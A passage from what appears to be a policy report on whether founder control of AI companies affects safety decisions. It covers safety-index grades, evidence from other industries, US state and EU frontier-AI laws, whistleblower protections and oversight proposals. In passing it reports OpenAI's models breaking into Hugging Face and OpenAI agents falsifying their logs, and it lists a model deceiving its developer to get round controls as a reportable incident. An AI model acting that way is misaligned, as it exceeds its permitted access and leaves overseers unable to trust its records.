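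Anthropic's decision does not quite match METR's estimate, because METR described a speed-up that had already happened and Anthropic relied on one it expected. Both could be right, since models may improve quickly on well-specified tasks while the rest of the research, such as choosing which experiments to run, speeds up much less. But Anthropic's wording also let the company meet the threshold without conceding that it had already crossed it when it wrote the August report. An assessor should ask for the drafts of that report and the data its writers had at the time.

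It is unclear how far METR's criticism caused the change. Five days is a short time to reach such a conclusion from nothing. METR would normally discuss its findings with a company before publishing them, and Anthropic may already have been revising its view. Anthropic's financial interests don't point clearly in one direction, since the same paragraph might attract investors with fast progress and worry them with a safety threshold.

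Putting the statement in a registration document gave Anthropic's directors a stronger personal reason to make sure it was accurate than a system card would have. American law requires the chief executive and a majority of the directors to sign such a filing, and investors can sue them over false or misleading statements in it. SpaceX's directors signed its filing on the same terms. However, signing a long prospectus doesn't make someone the decision owner for one finding in it.

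The immediate consequences were limited. Anthropic completed its flotation later that month. Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any training, because since February the company's policy had no longer committed it to pause on its own. An assessor next needs a dated list of the safeguards that the threshold requires, naming the person responsible for each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors could ask for the same list, and for an explanation of why METR reached a firmer conclusion than the company's own August report.

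## Ask whether ownership explains the difference

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about their safety decisions than xAI, while much of what is known about Meta's decisions comes from leaks and lawsuits. Founder control may explain this difference, but so may the many other ways these companies differ. Published ratings cover more companies and use the same questions for each.

### What the ratings measure

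The broadest recent comparison is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. A C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

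| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F |

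Companies can raise their scores a lot by publishing information. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Google does not publish its full whistleblowing policy, but it described one in the survey and scored 5.6 out of 10 for the policy's quality. OpenAI, which publishes its policy, scored 5.4. xAI skipped the survey this time and scored 1.0, based on answers it gave for the previous edition. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

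The grades for current harms measure safety more directly, because they cover test performance and real incidents. xAI failed this category partly because of Grok's sexualised images. However, Meta's products have billions of users, so they have far more chances to cause an incident than a small company's products.

The evidence stops on June 3, 2026, the month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The index had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but its comment on the timing of OpenAI's testing was a better guide to the break-in than that ranking. It noted that outside testers had finished only after OpenAI's staff were widely using the model, and it recommended assessing the risks of internal use earlier.

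SaferAI's framework scores depend entirely on what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit written commitments. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI average 19%, the same as the other nine companies they scored. Founders may control some of the start-ups among those nine, but these scores give little support to the claim that founder control makes companies less safe.

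### How often chance would produce the pattern

Suppose an index ranks seven companies and the three founder-controlled ones finish in the bottom three places. Three companies can occupy 35 different sets of places among seven (7 × 6 × 5 ÷ 6), and only one of those sets is the bottom three. If ownership made no difference, this result would happen by chance one time in 35, or about 3% of the time.

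The actual rankings are less clear-cut. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth, Meta fifth, and DeepSeek, which its founder Liang Wenfeng controls, seventh out of seven companies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, came sixth. The ranks of the three founder-controlled companies add up to 16, and 4 of the 35 possible combinations of three ranks add up to 16 or more, so chance would produce a result at least this bad about 11% of the time. In the 2026 index, the same three companies came fourth, seventh and eighth out of nine, and the equivalent figure is 19% (16 of 84 combinations).

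These figures leave Alphabet and Anthropic out of the founder-controlled group. Page and Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so Google DeepMind belongs in it by votes. Anthropic is harder to place. The trust elects most of its directors, but Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect a vote "regardless of how they vote". Adding the two companies reverses the pattern in the 2026 index:

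| Companies counted as founder-controlled | Their average score | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| The same, plus Google DeepMind | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| The same, plus Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 1.42 | 1.09 |

The last row is not evidence that founder control helps, because when the experts graded Anthropic in June 2026, its founders did not yet hold the share that was to give them 50.1% of the general vote. The table does show that the result depends heavily on which companies are labelled founder-controlled, and Mistral's label is doubtful too. If Mistral's founders can outvote everyone else, and Alphabet and Anthropic stay out of the group, the founder-controlled companies came fourth, seventh, eighth and ninth. Chance would produce a result at least that bad only 4 times in 126, or 3%, whereas the result without Mistral in the group is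 unremarkable.

Repeating the index every six months doesn't solve the problem, because it covers mostly the same companies with mostly the same indicators and experts. Using the index to test ownership is also somewhat circular, since one indicator grades company structure. In its evidence for an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation at length but listed Google and Meta only as for-profit companies, without mentioning their founders' votes. This probably has little effect on the ranking, since averaging the letter grades for the five domains that don't include that indicator gives the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie.

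Changes within a company are more informative. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, and the 2026 edition. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. Zuckerberg and Musk controlled their companies throughout, so a change of control can't explain these shifts. Some of the changes in rank may mean little, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in the December edition.

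### Evidence from other industries

Older industries have thousands of companies and official accident records. Few researchers have compared safety at supervoting companies with safety at others, so the best evidence is about related features, such as stock market pressure and the make-up of the board.

Some of the evidence favours founder control. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), compared injury records from American workplaces with their owners' financial results. Injury rates were about 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers had skimped on safety or overworked their staff to reach the target. A founder who can ignore analysts has less reason to do that. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found something similar in *Private Equity Buyouts and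 Workplace Safety* (2021). After private equity firms bought listed American companies, injury rates fell by about 11% to 15% of their earlier average, relative to comparable workplaces. This is weaker evidence for founder control, because a private equity owner can still dismiss the chief executive.

Pascual Berrone and colleagues (2010) studied 194 American companies that had to report their toxic emissions and found that family-controlled ones polluted less, especially near where they were based. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015) studied product recalls in industries that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. They found that companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options had more safety problems, but the link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder.

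Other research supports strong boards. François Neville and colleagues (2019) combined 135 studies from more than 20 countries and found that companies with more independent boards committed less misconduct on average, though much of this research covers financial misconduct rather than accidents. Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues (2021) examined 4,271 medical product recalls and found that companies with women on their boards announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner. A board's makeup may therefore affect safety, and a controlling founder usually decides who sits on it.

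These findings can all be true, because freedom from the stock market may make a company safer while a weak board makes it more dangerous, and supervoting shares can bring both that freedom and a weak board. None of the studies was a randomised experiment, so safer companies may have attracted different owners or directors. Injuries and recalls are common enough for managers to learn from them, but AI catastrophes may not be. Researchers could test supervoting shares more directly, because there are now plenty of companies to study. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

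### What else could explain the gap

Age fits the 2026 ranking better than ownership does. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all founded in 2023 and took the last three places. If the ranking were random, those three would come last only once in 84 times. New companies have had less time to write policies and hire testers. But Anthropic was founded in 2021 and came first. Also, anyone who compares nine companies on enough characteristics will eventually find one that matches the ranking.

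A shortage of safety staff could explain xAI's thin testing, whoever owned the company. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. However, Musk has the power to hire more safety staff, so the shortage may be how founder control led to thin testing rather than a separate explanation. An assessor should find out who set the safety budget and whether anyone had asked for more.

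The founders' own beliefs may matter more than their votes. Anthropic's founders set up the trust because they worried about advanced AI, so the same concern could explain both the company's structure and its higher grades. Founders who are confident in their own judgement may also be more likely to insist on keeping control. Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen (2017) found that founder chief executives of large American companies were more overconfident than hired ones. If a founder can easily drop a legal duty, its presence mostly reflects what he currently wants. xAI became a benefit corporation, with a stated duty to society, in April 2023 and gave up that status 13 months later. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still telling a court in May 2025 that it was a benefit corporation.

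Commercial position may also explain the difference. The three companies with the highest grades also build many of the strongest models, which attract more scrutiny from governments and large customers. A company trying to catch up may see safety work as something that can wait. Competition also seems to affect companies regardless of who owns them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

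### Does individual control widen the range of outcomes?

Even if founder control makes no difference on average, it could make both very good and very bad decisions more likely. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2005) studied 336 large American companies in the 1990s and found that share returns varied more at companies whose chief executive had more power, using founder status as one measure of power. Their study covers financial performance, but the same could happen with safety, because a founder who decides alone has nobody to correct his mistakes or weaken his best ideas.

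A founder who became alarmed could stop his company within a day, while a committee might carry on because nobody had the nerve to stop it. Someone who expects AI development to end badly might therefore welcome the wider range of decisions possible under founder control. But stopping one company would not by itself slow the others, while a founder can race ahead without their cooperation.

In a simple model, five companies are each run by a committee and each add 2 points of risk, for a total of 10. Suppose founders run them instead, and each founder is equally likely to be cautious and add nothing or to be reckless and add 4. The expected total is still 10. But if rivals take over some of the work that a cautious company gives up, the cautious founder's decision might still add 1 point. Each company then adds 2.5 points on average, and the expected total rises to 12.5.

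The argument weakens if one company's caution spreads to others. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made this conditional on rivals stopping too. A controlling founder could sign or break such an agreement without asking anyone.

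When the evidence is unclear, a board that decides by majority vote can be less likely than one person to stop a dangerous model. Suppose each of seven directors, judging independently, has a 40% chance of voting to stop such a model. Any one of them deciding alone would stop it 40% of the time, but a majority would do so only 29% of the time. If any director could order a temporary halt, the model would be halted 97% of the time. That rule would also produce many more false alarms, so the company would need a quick way to review each halt.

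### OceanGate and Boeing

In June 2023, the submersible *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. One was Stockton Rush, the founder and chief executive of OceanGate, which built the submersible. In 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, had written a report warning about the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate fired him and later sued him. Rush also chose not to have an independent body certify the vessel. The US Coast Guard's investigators concluded in 2025 that the deaths were preventable. They criticised the lack of effective oversight of Rush and said the company had threatened to fire people to silence concerns.

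A founder's wish to stay alive may not make him careful with AI, although some people hope it will. Rush had that incentive in its strongest form, since he rode in the submersible himself, but it didn't make him careful enough because he believed the submersible was safe.

Boeing had no controlling founder, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive. While competing with a new Airbus, the company equipped the 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing employees carried out some of the safety certification on the government's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and the others kept flying until after a second crash in March 2019. The board did not remove the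 chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, until that December.

At OceanGate, the warning reached the man who could act on it, and he rejected it. At Boeing, many people each made part of the decision, and the directors who could have intervened were not looking closely enough to know they should. An assessor of a founder-controlled company should therefore look hardest for someone who can stop the founder. At a board-governed company, it may be more useful to ask whether the engineers' doubts reach the directors and which person would have to respond to those doubts.

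## List what the law requires whoever owns the company

Some laws impose duties on an AI developer because of its size or its models, and a founder with 82% of the votes cannot waive them. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws for frontier models.

The American laws follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027, although the Illinois rules on safety frameworks and yearly audits begin in 2028.

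The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission could not demand information, access to models or recalls until August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one detailed way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted that part for the Commission.

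| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they must write about governance and decisions | A framework covering reviews before release or extensive internal use, and internal governance | The same topics, "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 | A framework with risk tiers and responsibilities, and a report on why and how the company decided to go ahead with each model |
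| What they must publish | The framework, any changes within 30 days, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
| How long they keep records | Five years for text cut from published documents | As in California | As in California. Audit reports: while the model is in use, plus five years | Ten years for technical documents, five for incidents |
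| How soon they report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What employees may report, and to whom | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague who can investigate | No rule in this act | As in California, plus the state's emergency agency | Breaches of the AI Act, under EU whistleblower law |
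| Who may inspect | The act gives nobody this power | The act gives nobody this power, but a new state office can add reporting rules | An independent auditor | The Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one violation. California and New York both started with tougher bills. California's lawmakers cut the top fine from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

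Founder control does affect one part of the test for who must comply. The revenue figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company under common control with the developer. A founder who controls a large business therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by keeping his AI laboratory in a separate small company.

New York also requires each developer to disclose its owners, but its rule could miss a controlling founder. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires an ownership statement, which the company must renew every two years. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded company must name only those with an interest of 50% or more. Based on SpaceX's filing, Musk would own about 46% of its shares after it goes public. Zuckerberg owns less than 14% of Meta's. Neither man would have to be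 named unless New York counts votes instead of shares. Illinois uses the same percentages.

### What the state laws require about decisions

Each state requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. Three of the topics directly concern safety decisions: how the company reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, how it manages the dangers of internal use, and how it uses governance to make sure that staff carry out the framework.

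Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that California and New York require identical, but the wording of the two laws differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" each one. A framework as vague as xAI's might satisfy California's law more easily than New York's.

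None of the three states requires a company to name a decision owner, record objections or explain why it went ahead with a release. They do require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved by the day it releases a new frontier model. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 six weeks late. Doing the same today would break Californian law if the model was above the computing threshold.

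A company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its employees use. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Less than two months passed between the first known warning signs in OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face break-in, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

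The record-keeping rule is also narrow. A company that cuts sensitive text from a document it has to publish must describe and justify the cut and keep the full version for five years. It has no general duty under these laws to keep the emails, drafts or objections behind a decision. California's list of violations that carry a fine does not expressly include throwing away the uncut text.

#### The Illinois audit

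Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, an auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, although the company may forbid copying or note-taking.

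The auditor must also assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. This is the closest any of the three states' laws comes to addressing who is responsible for each decision. An auditor could use this clause to find out whether the head of safety has ever stopped anything. No one has to sign the decision to release a model, although the lead auditor must sign the audit.

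The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, much as Enron paid Arthur Andersen. The audit tests whether the company followed the rules, including its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

### Which incidents start the clock

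The deadlines for reporting incidents look strict, but few events trigger them. In all three states, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to injury or death.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to injury or death.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

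The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the last of these could apply. OpenAI's agents falsified their logs, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Grok's sexualised images would not count in any of the three states.

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start as soon as a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for a full investigation. California's 15 days run from the date the company discovers the incident, and that date is easier to dispute.

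The European code covers a wider range of harm. It gives companies that have signed it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. OpenAI linked its tests to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so the five-day limit would have given it until July 25, assuming the code covers a model OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI told the public on July 21. The code also mentions sexual images made without consent among the risks companies should consider, so the 15-day limit might apply to the Grok images.

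The code also asks for more detail. A state report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in some cases, whether the incident involved internal use. The final European report must include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, which might reveal a bad decision. The company must submit it within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### How California protects a whistleblower

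SB 53 gives some employees strong protection, but an employee has to meet several conditions first.

1. **The employee must have the right job.** The law protects people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who stumbles on a problem does not qualify. Neither does a contractor, because lawmakers removed contractors from an earlier draft. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law.

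2. **The concern must be serious enough.** The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Breaking its own safety framework counts, and this is usually much easier to show than a danger to more than 50 people. A precise framework therefore gives staff more to report.

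3. **The report must go to the right person.** The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect a leak to a journalist. OpenAI's old exit agreements would conflict with the law if they stopped a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but SB 53 does not ban every promise not to criticise a company in public.

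4. **Large developers must accept anonymous reports.** They have to update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and what they have done about it. A suggestion box would not be enough, since the company needs some way to reply to a person it can't identify.

5. **The report must reach the top.** At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. The law does not expressly forbid showing it to him, however, so an assessor should check whether the company's own policy does.

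6. **The company must justify any punishment.** An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, taking into account whether the punishment might frighten other employees into silence, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

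Devin Kim could not use these rules because xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before they took effect. His warnings about biological weapons might qualify today if safety was part of his job. His report on racial bias probably would not, because bias is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

The fifth rule matters most where a founder controls the board. Kim says he told seven people, and none of them was an independent director. Under SB 53, an anonymous report about a catastrophic danger would have to reach the board within about three months. The directors could then no longer say nobody had told them, which might matter if shareholders later sued them for ignoring a warning.

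Illinois copied most of the first five rules and also lets employees report to its emergency agency. But its act omits the burden-of-proof rule, creates no right to sue, and sets no fine for retaliation. An employee dismissed in Illinois would have to rely on an older state law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law helps fill the gap and, unlike SB 53, also protects former employees and independent contractors.

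The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The experts who led work on the code's safety chapter thought existing protections were too limited and asked for a special reporting channel at the AI Office. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

### How the European code handles responsibility and decisions

The code comes much closer than the state laws to asking who decided. Its Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for a model's risks into four roles, and the code presumes that a company complies if it fills them all in this way:

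| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Senior executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | A senior executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who tells the board whether the system works |

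SpaceX could meet the first requirement by giving the job to its audit committee. A controlling founder could still overrule the people in any of these roles. But the code requires the board to oversee whether safety teams have enough people, money, information and computing power. If xAI really had only two or three people working on safety for most of 2025, an assessor could ask which directors had looked at that number.

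Under the code, a company can go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by the criteria in its framework. For biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, those criteria must include measurable tiers. xAI's framework of June 2026 refers to tiers but doesn't set them out. The AI Office has a right to the unredacted framework, so it may have a fuller version. If it doesn't, xAI has not done what it agreed to do.

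The company must also explain each decision to the AI Office in a report on the model, due by the time the model goes on the market. This requirement is the source of the document in METR's template that comes closest to a decision record. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can have up to 15 more business days for most of the report, but it must immediately send its reasons for going ahead.

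The code is weaker on records of decisions. Companies must keep descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market. They must also "keep track" of key decisions, but the ten-year rule does not clearly apply to these, and a company may wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it. This is risky because, according to the code's own introduction, information about the events leading to an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time anyone knows that it matters.

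#### Who has signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. It supported that chapter but considered other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI therefore has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

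Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign any part of the code. The company thought the code would hold back new products and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Founders control both Meta and SpaceX, but the two companies made different choices about the safety chapter, so founder control does not explain the difference.

Meta still has to obey the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for providers of the most advanced models: test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep them secure. Companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta has to prove by other means that it complies, and the Commission can't simply hold it to the code's four roles or its rule on key decisions. An assessor should ask Meta what it uses instead.

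### When authorities demand documents

The documents that companies write under these laws are mostly for outsiders. An authority can usually see what a company's staff wrote to each other only by demanding it.

On January 8, 2026, during the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models.

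An order of this kind stops the company from deleting documents while the authority decides which ones to ask for. That is especially useful if staff use disappearing messages, as OpenAI's witness said xAI's did in 2025. But it can't recover messages that have already disappeared. In late December, X made it easy to alter other people's photographs. If staff had discussed the change in messages that vanished within a week, many could have been gone before the order arrived. The order was due to expire at the end of December 2026, and an assessor should check whether the Commission has extended it.

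American authorities have also used general powers, as when Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI and the New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceX. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. A search lets investigators choose what to take, instead of leaving the first selection to the company as a subpoena does.

New York's original AI safety bill would have let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version dropped that power and moved oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write new reporting rules, so it could still ask companies to report more.

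### Whether Washington can override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order's two main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Only a court or Congress could overturn one, and neither had overturned any of these three laws by early December 2026.

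States continued to enact AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed in July.

All three states have a procedure for accepting a federal incident-reporting standard if it is about as strict as their own or stricter. Illinois would also let companies follow a federal standard in place of other parts of its act, but only if that standard also required independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so an assessor should ask a company that sells models to the military whether it thinks any of its contracts override the law.

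### A founder overrules the safety staff

In an invented example, a company with a controlling founder falls under all three state laws and has signed the European code. On March 1, 2028, its safety team reports that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its safeguards fail too often. The founder thinks the team is exaggerating and releases the model on Monday, March 6.

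| When | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | The public | A summary of the risk assessment and its results |
| March 6 | The AI Office | Why the company considers the risk acceptable and how it decided |
| By March 27 | The AI Office | The rest of the report on the model, if it allowed a delay |
| Within a month of an anonymous report | The employee who made it | What the company has done about it |
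| Within three months of that report | Officers and directors, with a possible exception for the founder if it accuses him | The report and the company's response |
| At the next yearly audit | The Illinois auditor | Unredacted documents, and whether the company followed its framework |
| Within 30 days of receiving the audit report | The public | A summary and a redacted copy |
| After a critical safety incident | New York and Illinois within 72 hours, California within 15 days | What happened, in brief |

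The public summary has to include the poor test results. Leaving them out could amount to a misleading statement about a catastrophic risk, which all three states forbid. The summary doesn't have to mention that the safety team objected or that the founder overruled the team.

The AI Office would learn more, because the company must describe how it decided. But the company could accurately write that its leaders had reviewed the evidence and found the risk acceptable, without mentioning the disagreement. To find out about it, the AI Office would have to be suspicious enough to ask for the record of key decisions.

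Whether the founder's decision broke the law depends largely on the company's framework. If the framework forbids releasing such a model until its safeguards pass a certain test, the company has violated it and California can seek a fine of up to $1 million. The safety team could also report the violation to the attorney general without having to show that a catastrophe was likely. If the framework leaves the judgement to the company's leaders, the founder may have followed it.

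He could also change the framework before releasing the model. Suppose he removes the test on Friday, March 3, and releases the model on Monday, March 6. The state laws give the company until April 2 to publish the new version and its reasons, so for nearly four weeks after the release the public could be reading a rule that no longer applied. The AI Office would have the new version by March 10, also after the release. A company that kept the old text on its website might be making a misleading statement, but somebody would have to find out and sue.

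The founder's messages to the safety team and the objectors' names would probably stay secret unless a lawsuit, subpoena or leak revealed them. Even the incident reports and internal-use summaries that the company sends to the states are exempt from public-records requests. If someone on the safety team had used the anonymous channel in early March, the other directors might learn of the objection by early June. By then the model would have been on sale for three months, and the founder could replace any director who tried to withdraw it.

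## Decide what further oversight could require

None of the laws in force would have stopped the founder in that example from releasing the model on March 6. Proposals for stronger oversight range from requiring a company to disclose who could have refused to requiring it to wait for a government's permission. An assessor should first ask who can cancel each arrangement. A founder with most of the votes can drop a voluntary promise whenever he likes and can often pay to get out of a contract, but he can't cancel a statute.

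### Published answers and named owners

In the mildest proposal, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that every laboratory state publicly who inside it can say no and who is accountable for saying yes, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer counts only if it includes a person's name, the date the arrangement took effect and a number that outsiders can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there has been none.

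Each company would also publish a governance map showing who holds each power, who can override that person and which body must be told about an override. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to keep a similar map of their senior managers' responsibilities. The regulators also approve people for the most senior posts and can fine or ban them.

At SpaceX, every line of an accurate map would lead to Musk, because he can remove any other director. Publishing the map would not reduce his power. He could validly answer the question about who inside can say no by writing that he alone can stop a release and has never done so. But customers and investors would then know that no one else could stop a release, and SpaceX could not later claim otherwise. The map would take little work to produce, although it would also show outsiders whom to pressure.

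Rosenbacke and colleagues expect every laboratory to express support and most to publish fluent answers that nobody can check. They propose that an independent body of five to seven people judge the answers. No laboratory or fund being judged could have a seat, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of the body's money. Its only power would be to publish its opinion, and it would dissolve after two years if nobody took part.

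Requiring a decision owner for every safety decision goes further, because it makes a person responsible for each choice before anyone knows how it will turn out. A founder could still name a subordinate who would lose his job for refusing to sign, or name himself, knowing that nobody at the company could discipline him.

A law could penalize executives who knowingly sign false records of safety decisions. After Enron's collapse, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A similar law for safety decisions would apply to a founder who runs his company, whatever his share of the votes. It would punish only lying about the evidence, so a founder could still make a reckless decision and record it honestly. It might also make cautious executives slower to sign.

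### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators permanently and called on every frontier company to do the same. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

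Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same step. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not in itself commit SpaceX to anything. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work.

Embedded evaluators could see much of what decision records leave out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who follow decisions about how the company builds and releases models and speak directly to employees. An evaluator who had heard an engineer object to a release could check whether the objection appeared in the record. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

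A founder could give evaluators access but make sensitive decisions where they can't see them, such as in disappearing messages or an email account at another of his companies. He could also keep adding exceptions to the evaluators' access until they saw little that mattered. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and publishing every limit on access, so that outsiders could see the exceptions growing.

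Voluntary access also lets a company choose who checks it. Three days before Amodei's commitment, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. In December, a British minister told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), but it can do so only when the companies agree.

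#### Who pays the evaluators

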